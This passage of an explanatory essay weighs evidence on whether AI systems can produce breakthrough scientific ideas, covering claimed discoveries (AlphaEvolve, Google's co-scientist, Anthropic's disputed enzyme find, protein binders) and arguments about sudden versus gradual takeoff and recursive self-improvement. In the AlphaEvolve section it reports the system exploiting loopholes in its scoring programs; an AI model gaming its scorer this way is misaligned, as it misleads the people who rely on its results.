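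General relativity is a fairer target in this respect, because the old data contained a way to check it. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and Einstein's finished theory gave that number. Even so, a model's success on this one puzzle would not show good judgement. Uranus had also strayed from its predicted path, because of an unseen planet, Neptune. Urbain Le Verrier, who had predicted where to find Neptune, wrongly proposed another unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit. A good historical test would include both puzzles, so that a model couldn't pass by proposing a new theory of gravity for every anomaly.

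### What a decisive experiment would look like

Hiroaki Kitano, a Japanese systems biologist, proposed the best-known public target for future systems, the Nobel Turing Challenge. It calls for an AI scientist that can autonomously make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2050. He also asks whether such a system would work so much like a leading human scientist that nobody could tell the difference. Requiring Nobel-worthy discoveries sets a high and fairly clear bar for importance, but recognition can be slow, as Shechtman's 29-year wait shows. The committee's decision also would not show who contributed the idea unless someone had kept records.

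RAND's commentary suggests a quicker standard, in which a model makes an original prediction of a fundamentally new phenomenon and a laboratory later confirms it. For the result to be convincing, the developers would need to deposit the model, every prompt and the prediction with an outside body before an independent laboratory runs the experiment. The prompt should name a broad field and let the model choose the question. Specialists should record beforehand how likely they think the prediction is, so that nobody can call it obvious afterwards. If one prediction clearly succeeded under these conditions and other scientists built on the result, that would refute the claim that AI can never have a breakthrough idea.

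A convincing negative result would take far more work. Suppose that one expert proposal in 1,000 leads to a breakthrough. A machine as good as the experts would still have a 37% chance of producing no breakthroughs in 1,000 proposals, and about 3,000 proposals would be needed to reduce that chance to 5%. If each took 103 hours to carry out, as in the Stanford study, one researcher would need about 170 years to test them all. In most sciences, each proposal would take much longer than 103 hours.

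## Discoveries and designs claimed outside mathematics

Outside mathematics, most claimed discoveries can't be confirmed until experiments are done, and the company that sells the AI is often the first to report them. The strongest claims up to late 2026 differ in what was new, which of the five jobs of research the AI did, and who confirmed the result.

### Melvin's asymmetric experiment

The earliest of these claims doesn't involve a language model. In 2014 Mario Krenn, a doctoral student at the University of Vienna, wanted an experiment that would produce a particular quantum state of light. Physicists make such states by sending a laser beam through crystals, lenses and mirrors, and the hard part is finding the right arrangement. Krenn and his fellow students spent months at a blackboard without finding one, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?*

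Krenn then wrote a program called Melvin. It combines optical parts at random, calculates the state each arrangement would produce, and keeps those that meet the target. It can also reuse a successful arrangement as a building block. It found a design after running overnight. Anton Zeilinger, Krenn's adviser and later a Nobel laureate, found the asymmetric design counterintuitive because the desired state was symmetric. He thought some bias had kept the students from seeing it. The experiment worked four years later.

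Random search helped here because it was not restricted by the assumption that a symmetric result needs a symmetric apparatus. But Krenn had chosen the state, the parts and the test, and the design solved a problem within ordinary quantum optics. Robert Fickler, who worked on the experiment, saw the advance as one of speed and thought the group could have found the design too, though he added that it hadn't.

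Another of Melvin's designs had a wider effect because people turned it into a concept that others could use. Krenn and colleagues studied why the design worked, and in 2017 they published a general method for entangling photons. The method overlaps the photons' paths so that it is impossible to tell which crystal produced them.

### AlphaEvolve and the search through programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses a language model's suggestions where Melvin used random changes. It works as follows:

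1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores any version of the first.
2. AlphaEvolve takes some earlier versions from a database and shows them, with their scores, to Google's Gemini models.
3. The models propose edits.
4. The scoring program runs each edited version.
5. The database keeps the best versions, plus some unusual ones so that the search doesn't settle on a single approach too early. The cycle then starts again.

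AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The school method needs 8 multiplications for two 2×2 grids, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7. A 4×4 grid is a 2×2 grid of smaller grids, so using his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. AlphaEvolve found a method for complex numbers that takes 48. Applied five times over, to grids with 1,024 rows, it needs about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method, since (48/49)^5 is about 0.90.

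Anyone can confirm this result by multiplying out the algebra, but its importance is modest because AlphaEvolve used known means to improve a long-standing record. Abraham Waksman published a 46-multiplication method in 1970, although nobody can apply it repeatedly to larger grids because it relies on a × b being equal to b × a, which is false for grids. Mathematicians also know methods that need far fewer multiplications for extremely large grids.

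Google also reported practical gains. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and a faster version of one routine cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A change to an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips removed unnecessary bits, and the company's engineers checked the circuit. The efficiency figures are the company's own.

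Others have since built similar systems. ShinkaEvolve, which the Japanese company Sakana AI released in September 2025, was designed to need far fewer trials, and found a record-setting way to pack 26 circles into a square after about 150 trials. Later that year, Terence Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It usually matched the best known answer and sometimes beat it, but it was also good at exploiting loopholes in the scoring programs. Much therefore depends on the person who writes the score, because the system has no step for checking whether the score measures the right thing.

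### A hypothesis the laboratory already had

Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, takes a research question in ordinary language. Several agents propose, debate and rank answers, then refine the best. Before the announcement, Google invited José Penadés and Tiago Costa, microbiologists at Imperial College London, to try it. They asked it a question whose answer they had already found in the laboratory but not yet published.

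Penadés and Costa wanted to know how certain pieces of DNA, which spread between bacteria by hijacking viruses, get into so many different species. The pieces can build a virus's shell but not its tail, which determines which bacteria the virus can enter. The two researchers had found that the shells pick up tails from many kinds of virus, and the co-scientist proposed the same explanation. Quanta Magazine describes it as arriving among other ideas that were not very good, but the researchers' paper says the system ranked it first. A scientist who didn't already know the answer would have needed that ranking to pick out the right idea.

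The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, the page for a podcast episode with the two scientists, overstates the system's independence when it says that the system put the hypothesis forward "entirely on its own". Penadés and Costa had framed the question and given the system their 2023 paper, which already described these pieces of DNA stealing tails. The missing step was that the tails could come from other viruses outside the cell. Costa thought his own intuition had kept him from an idea that was fairly obvious in retrospect.

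The test is still useful because nobody had published the answer and experiments had already confirmed it. The co-scientist made a connection that had taken two experts years, though those years included doing the experiments. In Boden's terms, the idea was P-creative. One success doesn't show how often the system is right. Penadés also doubted whether a machine could ask a very good question or set aside what people had published.

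### The enzyme claim and the Copenhagen group

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that its scientists gave "only high-level direction". Biologists first noticed CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, as an odd row of repeats in bacterial DNA, and researchers later turned it into a tool for editing genes.

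The agents searched for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Their prompt was to find "interesting new examples", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) reports that 949 agent sessions ran for 21.5 hours without human intervention. The agents found more than 200,000 genes for this type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent noticed a row of repeated units and a gene for a partner protein near one of those 20. It counted the repeats, measured the distance between them and searched the literature before reporting to the researchers.

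Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases, in their preprint *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Each repeated unit is about 200 DNA letters long. During infection, the virus makes many RNA copies of the units, which appear as separate pieces. Nobody yet knows what the system does, but Yoon and colleagues suggest, based on these separate pieces, that a set of different RNAs may direct the enzyme.

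A 2021 paper on MarsHill, a virus from American pig farms, had already identified the enzyme and proposed an associated RNA. The paper did not describe the repeats or the partner gene, which Anthropic claims to have found first, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*.

An experiment in the preprint suggests how the agent noticed the repeats. The researchers gave seven Claude models the same DNA and asked them to describe the system. When the DNA was in the prompt, the four most capable models found the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. When it was in files, with analysis tools available, one model's rate fell to 32%. In 39% of its attempts, that model never read a stretch long enough to contain more than one repeat. Standard software searches for features specified in advance, so reading the raw sequence can reveal features that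 nobody thought to specify.

A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying these enzymes for four years and called the announcement "essentially the same finding". The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* summarises a New York Times report of his account. He says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before the announcement. The group had analysed the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic says its AI located by itself. He had also used Claude for three years and uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript on the enzymes. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) carries the same report.

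Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team has no access to them. Mestre's group may well have found the system first, even though it had not published the discovery. It is harder to establish whether Claude relied on his drafts. The session transcripts show an agent noticing repeats in raw DNA, but they can't rule out that earlier training made the model more likely to look there. Outsiders would need access to the training data to check.

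Two pieces of evidence suggest that Claude didn't need the drafts. In the seven-model experiment, the capable models could identify the repeats when given the DNA. In the same week as the announcement, a team that included Stanford researchers posted a preprint on similar arrays beside a different enzyme family. They had used a model trained only on DNA, so its training data included no dissertations. This evidence makes it plausible that Anthropic's find was independent, but does not prove it.

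The find's importance is also unsettled. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it preliminary but told the UN Security Council that it "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism". Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota found the results very interesting, but pointed out that they don't demonstrate gene editing or explain what is happening. CRISPR's history supports his caution. Japanese researchers noticed its repeats in 1987, other scientists showed experimentally in 2007 that it defends bacteria against viruses, and the gene-editing tool followed in 2012. Claude's find resembles the 1987 step. It is a good example of noticing something odd, which sceptics often say machines can't do, but nobody has yet provided the explanation that might make it a breakthrough idea.

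### Proteins and viruses that worked in the laboratory

Engineering claims are easier to judge because a design either works or it doesn't. In August 2026 Anthropic published the results of a campaign in which Claude designed binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target protein, as many drugs do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts* reports working designs for 14 of 15 targets. Anthropic reported the results itself, but two outside laboratories tested the designs.

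Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that more than 20% of the designs from two models worked, with success rates on individual targets ranging from 0 to 90%. People did little after writing the first prompt. On one target, RBX1, 40% of the designs by the model Mythos Preview worked. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* gives a success rate of 3.7% for human entrants in an earlier public competition. At those rates, ten independent designs would include at least one success 99% of the time for Mythos Preview and 31% of the time for the human entrants.

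The comparison somewhat overstates Claude's advantage. The competition took place earlier, when entrants may have had weaker tools, and the 3.7% figure covers all entrants rather than the best one. Most of the targets were also standard benchmarks that researchers had studied extensively. Adaptyv Bio, the company that ran the competition, describes a system of this kind as a general model that plans the work and operates specialist programs for predicting and designing proteins. People built those programs, and running them from a simple script without Claude would help show how much Claude's decisions added.

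Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, used models trained on DNA to write complete virus genomes based on ΦX174, a small virus that infects bacteria. Sixteen of the genomes produced working viruses, according to Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages*. One of these viruses packages its DNA with a protein similar to that of a distantly related virus. Contrary Research's *The World’s First AI-Generated Virus* (2026) reports that the peer-reviewed paper appeared in Science in August 2026, and that a mixture of the new viruses killed bacteria that had become resistant to ΦX174.

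The virus project is better confirmed because it passed peer review, but the machine did more of the work in the protein campaign. In both projects, people set the goal and chose a well-understood starting point.

| Claim | What was new | What the machine did | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melvin | An arrangement of optical parts | Proposed it and checked it by calculation | The physicists, by experiment four years later |
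| AlphaEvolve's matrix method | A method with 48 multiplications | Proposed it; a human-written program scored it | Anyone who checks the algebra |
| AI co-scientist | One step beyond published work, which the laboratory had already taken | Proposed it and ranked it first | The laboratory's earlier experiments |
| ART | The repeats and partner gene, though Mestre disputes priority | Decided what looked interesting, noticed the pattern and made the first checks | Nobody has established its function |
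| Protein binders | The molecules | Planned the campaign and designed them with specialist programs | Two outside laboratories |
| Virus genomes | The genomes | Proposed the sequences | The researchers' own laboratory work, with peer review |

The ART agents had the most freedom in framing the work, because "interesting" could mean many things. The importance of their claimed result is also the least certain.

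### Looking for an effect on science as a whole

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that language models were already changing how science works. They analyzed the full texts of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences. For each measure, they fitted a trend line that could bend in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and tested whether it did.

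The clearest change was in vocabulary. Of 14,484 common words, 796, including "underscore", became significantly more frequent after 2022, while 199, including "good", declined. Another 71, such as "delve", rose and then fell. But the variety of words within papers showed no significant break, and the density of scientific terms kept rising as before.

To measure the variety of topics, Bekkerman and colleagues compared random pairs of papers by how often each term appears in them. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for papers that use the same terms equally often and 1 for papers with no terms in common. The average distance stayed almost flat in mathematics and physics. It fell in computer science, but that decline began long before 2022 and has slowed slightly. In the health and life sciences it seemed to fall sharply after 2022, but most of the fall disappeared when the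 researchers removed 105 stock phrases about licences, authors' roles and similar matters.

There were some exceptions. Author teams in Asian computer science grew faster after 2022, and so did the number of papers in computer science and physics. Reference lists in the health and life sciences also lengthened faster, and Bekkerman and colleagues think this may be because researchers used language models to review the literature. Longer lists would add to the known distortion of the disruption index.

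These results are good evidence against the claim that language models had made scientific writing much more uniform by 2025, but they are much weaker evidence about breakthroughs. A new idea in one paper would hardly change an average over 2.5 million papers, and a field's vocabulary may not change until years after its ideas do. The data also end before the claims made in 2026.

### A ceiling or a delay

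In a May 2026 critique, Bisht and colleagues argue that agents built on language models are not suited to autonomous natural science, and that more computing and better tools won't fix this. They don't claim AI scientists are impossible, and they exempt mathematics because proofs are quick to check. They propose training on simulators, keeping an explicit record of what an agent believes and how strongly, and registering AI hypotheses in public before anyone tests them.

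In one experiment, 12 leading models read recent papers and proposed new hypotheses that would extend the work, and their hypotheses were similar. In materials science, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ones, while ten from ten different models amounted to only 3.6. In biology, the number rose from 2.6 to 3.1. Consulting several companies' models therefore adds little variety. However, the experiment compared models only with one another, and ten scientists who had all just read the same paper might also think alike.

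They also cite Ríos-García and colleagues' study of more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields. Agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. The choice of underlying model explained far more of the variation in success than the software around it. This supports the claim that better tools are not enough but counts against the claim that better models won't help.

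One reason for the thin record is that natural science has fewer problems like the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have stated exactly and agree is important. A machine that solves such a problem gets recognition at once, while a biologist who sees an unexplained row of repeats must first find out whether it matters. Companies also started late, and Anthropic formed its biology group only in the spring of 2026. Testing can also lag far behind prediction, as it has in materials science. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME program predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, of which other scientists had independently made 736 by the time of publication. That small number mostly reflects how few anyone had tried to make. A later review is more damaging, because it found that the overwhelming majority of the proposals failed on novelty, feasibility or usefulness.

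If delay were the main cause, the first confirmed successes should come where tests are quick. The record fits this, since laboratories can test protein binders and small viruses much faster than a new drug. If so, faster laboratories should bring more successes. In July 2026, the US Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence (AI), Synthetic Biology, and Robotics Combine to Improve Enzymes* described a system that combines AI with a robotic laboratory to improve industrial enzymes.

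Experts can often tell whether a hypothesis is new before anyone tests it, so slow laboratories don't explain everything. In 2025, reviewers examined 850 claims from Kosmos, an AI research system that reads about 1,500 papers in a typical run. *Can AI discover new science?*, from the investment firm newsletter Air Street Press, reports that they judged 79.4% of the claims to be supported by the evidence, but only about 60% of the hypotheses that connected different fields. They thought one proposed mechanism in materials science was probably correct but not obviously new, and they disagreed about whether another, in cancer biology, was new.

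The shortage of confirmed designs therefore looks mostly like a delay. The shortage of new concepts could be a delay or a lasting limit, and it would persist for a while in either case. ART may provide an early test, because no one has yet worked out what the repeats do. If an agent proposed the correct mechanism before any person did, that would be much better evidence that a machine had an idea of its own than the original find was.

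## The case that the ability could arrive suddenly

If AI will eventually produce new concepts, they could come after a long series of near misses or with little warning. Researchers were arguing about this before modern language models existed, and results from 2025 and 2026 gave both sides some support. Part of the disagreement is about what "sudden" means.

### Three senses of "sudden"

If a high jumper improves by a centimetre a month, her results at a two-metre bar will change suddenly from failure to success, even though her improvement is steady. The change will surprise a coach who expected it to take another year, but not one who measured every jump.

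In the same way, AI's measured success could jump without a jump in its underlying ability. A jump in ability would require a new system to be far better than the earlier trend implied. Progress can also be sudden relative to what people predicted, even when ability improves smoothly. The Riemann proof was sudden in this last sense. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) notes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that days before the announcement, the central estimate on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was that someone would settle the hypothesis in 2035. The forecasting error alone doesn't show that AI's ability jumped.

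Fast progress is also possible without a jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* contrasts AI that gradually speeds up AI research, making later stages much faster, with a single insight that takes AI from far below human level to human level or beyond. *Takeoff speeds and discontinuities* likewise treats a feedback loop and a jump without self-improvement as separate questions, so someone can expect either one and doubt the other.

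### Long chains of steps

A research project can fail because of one bad step. If it has 50 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability r, the whole project succeeds with probability r^50.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 50 steps | Length of project with an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | About 7 steps |
| 99% | 61% | About 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | About 693 steps |

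Each row has a tenth of the errors of the row above. A test using only 50-step projects would show almost no successes at 90% and frequent success at 99%, even though the length of project the system can manage grows tenfold with each row. So steady improvement can produce a jump in measured success, and tracking project length can give advance warning of it.

Like LeCun's argument about errors, the calculation is weak because it assumes that nobody can repair a mistake. It also assumes that all the steps are about equally hard. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents in summer 2026 could do the engineering but were poor at deciding what counted as a fair test of an idea. If 49 steps each succeed 99.9% of the time and one judgement succeeds 5% of the time, the project succeeds about 5% of the time, and making the 49 steps perfect would barely help. If better training raised the judgement's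 success rate to 60%, the project's would rise to 57%.

Steadily rising reliability could produce breakthrough ideas quite abruptly if they depend mainly on long, careful work, though reliability on the other steps matters much less if they depend on one rare leap.

### Thresholds as models grow

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. For example, small versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, scored close to zero on simple arithmetic problems, but scores rose sharply at about 13 billion weights. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted this. If originality emerged in the same way, even a long record of failure would be weak evidence that the next model would fail too.

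Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the choice of measure. Suppose a model must give a five-digit answer and gets no credit unless every digit is right. If its accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. Counting correct digits would show a much smoother improvement. On one large collection of tasks, more than 92% of apparent cases of emergence came from two measures that gave no partial credit.

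The reply explains many curves, but the jumps still matter. One false step invalidates a proof, so an all-or-nothing measure is often the right one for research.

In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that models did no better than guessing on some tasks until their error in predicting text fell below a certain value. This threshold remained even when the researchers used continuous scores. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues showed that such thresholds can be partly predictable. They gave smaller models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and used the results to predict when it would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing.

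A small experiment suggests how an ability can develop gradually but appear suddenly. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks on problems such as clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. The networks memorised the examples and then, much later, quite abruptly began to answer unseen problems correctly. Neel Nanda and colleagues then worked out the method that one such network had learned, and found that it had been forming gradually before the score on unseen problems improved.

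None of these researchers measured breakthrough ideas, and the tasks all had known answers. Their results suggest that an unexpected jump is possible, but give no reason to expect one at any particular model size. If researchers knew what to look for inside a model, they might see the ability forming before it produced anything, but nobody knows what the internal signs of a breakthrough idea would be.

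### A missing ingredient

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain works, expects a jump in the underlying ability. In his view language models will never reach superintelligence, by which he means figuring things out much better and faster than people in essentially all fields. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues roughly as follows:

1. The human cortex uses more or less one learning method throughout, and the plan for the whole brain fits in a fairly small genome.
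2. With that method, people invented farming, science and computers, for which evolution had not prepared them.
3. So a fairly simple and very general learning method exists, and language models don't have it.
4. A system with this method would have to work its way up to human understanding instead of copying it from text. It would therefore look unimpressive until late in its development, and little more work would take it past human level.
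5. So the step from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent may take between zero and two years, and between zero and 30 person-years of research.

Byrnes compares this to AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but going far beyond it took very little more. Language models, by contrast, gain a great deal of ability early on by imitating human text, but Byrnes thinks this also naturally limits them to existing human knowledge.

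The argument depends most on its fourth step. AlphaZero had fixed rules and could easily play millions of games, while a system that had to learn chemistry would need experiments. Byrnes replies that anyone who expects smooth progress must name something that would let the new systems look promising but keep them from superintelligence for years, and he can't think of anything. Slow experiments are a plausible answer for the natural sciences, but not for mathematics.

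His critics also question whether the simple method exists. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* points out that several rival designs for language models have matched the standard transformer without substantially beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another replies that the limit these designs share may come from the whole approach. A third commenter gives a reason to take Byrnes seriously even if language models stall. A training run with roughly as much computing as a human brain uses in a lifetime costs about $200,000, and the commenter expects that to fall to about $30,000 within five years. Many more groups could then afford to try unusual methods.

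Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to show that a problem can resist a large prize and great fame and still have an elegant solution. The events of 2026 support that part of the analogy, at least by showing that a long record of failure did not mean another long wait. But they count against his expectation that language models would remain research tools in the same category as a search engine. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher whom Häggström quotes, argues that if the Riemann hypothesis turned out to be easier than people expected, radically more efficient AI algorithms may also be easier to find. That is a fair reason to be less confident that the missing method is far away. However, Lean could check every attempt at the Riemann proof, and nobody has a comparable test for a half-finished theory of learning.

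### More agents on the same problem

A company can also improve its results by running more agents. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run used 10,000 agents for 88 hours. If they all ran the whole time, they did as much work as a single agent running continuously for about 100 years.

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a particular idea in one attempt, and a checker can recognise the idea when it appears. Each year, better training makes an attempt ten times as likely to succeed, and the company pays for ten times as many independent attempts.

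| Year | Chance per attempt | Number of attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Second | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 63% |
| Third | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | Nearly 100% |

Both inputs grow at a steady rate, yet solving the problem goes from practically hopeless to practically certain in two years. A large budget could produce the same change in a week without improving the model.

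This mechanism works only when a system has some chance of producing the idea and a person or program can recognise it. If every agent tends to make the same wrong assumption, a million agents may be hardly better than a hundred. So search could bring sudden success on well-stated problems whose solutions can be checked reliably, but for a new scientific concept it would probably give experts many more proposals to read.

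### AI that improves AI

Each of these mechanisms would take effect sooner if AI sped up AI research. Better models could help researchers find better training methods, which would produce still better models. People often call this recursive self-improvement, though they disagree about how strong the feedback must be to qualify.

Anthropic reports large changes in its own work. According to its *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. *RSI Is the New AGI* reproduces a chart in which the company's code output per person reaches eight times its earlier level. In a September 2026 post about measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its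 own models to make those ratings.

At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a chart described by the programmer Willison (2026). Most of the rise came after late July, when Willison guesses staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. In September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of its successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

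These figures describe how much work AI does, and most don't measure how much faster research advances. More code may not speed up research much if researchers are waiting for experiments or choosing the wrong ones. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. The robot could pick many apples and still leave the high branches to people.

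#### How strong the loop must be

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a condition for the loop to sustain itself. They track algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half the computing to train a model of the same ability. E is the percentage by which the pace of new improvements rises when efficiency rises by 1%, with staff and computing held constant. E includes the effect of the help researchers get from more capable models.

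If E is below 1, growth slows as the easy improvements run out. If E is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant percentage rate. If E is above 1, growth speeds up even without extra people or chips. For example, with E = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about 29%, since 2^(0.5 − 1) is 0.71. With E = 1.2, each doubling raises the growth rate by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this condition with data from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They calculate that a one-point rise must make AI research at least 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that each point has made it 9% more productive since coding agents arrived. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, a 9% gain per point would multiply research productivity by about 3.3 in a year, while a 15% gain would multiply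 it by about 7. By this estimate, the loop was strong but not self-sustaining, and they think it has been getting stronger.

That estimate relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, so it could easily be wrong by enough to change the answer. Two of the paper's nine contributors call the calibration "very loose" in *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note from METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities. They conclude that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Even a loop below the threshold can make breakthroughs come sooner, because companies keep adding chips and researchers.

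#### How the loop could stall

An acceleration could also fade soon after it starts. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's computing use to a tenth would reduce the total from 100 units to 55. Eliminating the process would reduce the total only to 50. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of short-lived acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with new designs for models. Shortages of data, computing and human judgement could also slow progress, they write.

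They also distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad abilities, which matter for the wider economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could become much better at code and parts of mathematics while improving far more slowly at choosing questions in biology. Häggström expects AI to be capable enough to start the loop within months, partly because mathematics has much in common with AI research. This claim, like a similar one by Yudkowsky, is most plausible for the parts of AI research that a program can score.

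Even a self-sustaining loop need not make AI's abilities shoot up without limit. Ord shows that this would require the time each round of the loop takes to shrink rapidly towards zero. If successive rounds took six months, three months, one and a half months and so on, infinitely many would fit into a year. But if training and testing a model made every round take at least a month, 100 rounds would take more than eight years. Growth could still be faster than exponential, and it might well seem sudden to people living through it.

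### The case for gradual arrival

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has made the best-known case that powerful AI will arrive through many intermediate steps. According to a summary of his *Takeoff speeds* (2018), it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. If the final system would transform the world, the slightly worse one would already have changed it a great deal.

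Christiano's gradual takeoff would still bring rapid economic growth. He expects the world economy to double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has grown in modern history. He also gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third in his debate with Yudkowsky, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

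Competition strengthens his argument, because many companies looking for any advantage are likely to find a useful partial version of an ability and sell it. Christiano uses this point to answer an objection from human evolution. People are vastly better than chimpanzees at technology, though the two species separated recently in evolutionary terms, which might suggest that intelligence has a sharp threshold. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technological skill, whereas AI developers do select for usefulness and so should find more of the intermediate stages.

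The argument is weaker if an ability has no useful partial version. A nuclear chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, and half that mass produces no explosion. Byrnes thinks the missing learning method is similar, because its early versions would be less useful than existing language models.

Breakthrough ideas do seem to have weaker versions. Claude suggested the right length for a chain of functions in the Riemann proof, a smaller concept within someone else's approach, and another group of Claude agents noticed an unexplained row of repeats in viral DNA. If Christiano's argument is right, contributions roughly like these should come before a machine produces a major new theory. They might also be the best this kind of system can do, so they don't prove that larger ideas will follow.

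#### What earlier technologies did

Past technologies can help show how often progress jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how the research group AI Impacts looked for discontinuities in 38 technological trends. The group extrapolated each trend and asked how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, a new development had delivered at once. Ten developments clearly delivered more than a century's worth.

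Nuclear weapons were one of them. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from about half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. If the earlier growth was exponential, doubling every 500 years, that jump equalled more than 5,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

About 32% of the trends contained at least one of these very large jumps. The share for technology in general is probably lower, because the group partly chose trends that people had suggested as likely examples. *A prior for technological discontinuities* starts from a separate list of 50 technologies and estimates that about four, or 8%, would have such a jump. In Grace's data, the average trend had a 0.1% chance of one in any given year. If AI resembled the average trend, its chance of such a jump would be about 1% over a decade.

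It is uncertain whether the ability will arrive suddenly. The strength of chess programs rose so smoothly that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the modern enthusiasm for neural networks, was only a few years ahead of a short trend. These are only two cases, and neither concerns original ideas.

Grace's study also explains how gradual progress can cause a real jump. Passenger ships had been getting faster for decades when the first non-stop flight crossed the Atlantic in 1919, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aircraft had improved gradually in speed and range since 1903, but they could not make the crossing until they could fly about 1,600 miles. Someone following their progress could have seen the jump coming, though there was no sign of it in the Atlantic crossing records alone.

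A similar threshold could exist for ideas. Models may be getting better at framing problems but still not be good enough for scientists to use their suggestions. Measuring that skill separately would be more informative than waiting for a famous discovery.

The data also partly support the case for rapid change. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those the change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI's originality would be a reason to expect further fast progress.

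### What happened in 2025 and 2026

The rise in scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a mathematics test from Epoch AI, looks at first like strong evidence for sudden arrival. The best score was about 5% when the test came out in July 2025, and it later reached 48%. In September 2026, 14 months after the release, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the technology site QbitAI.

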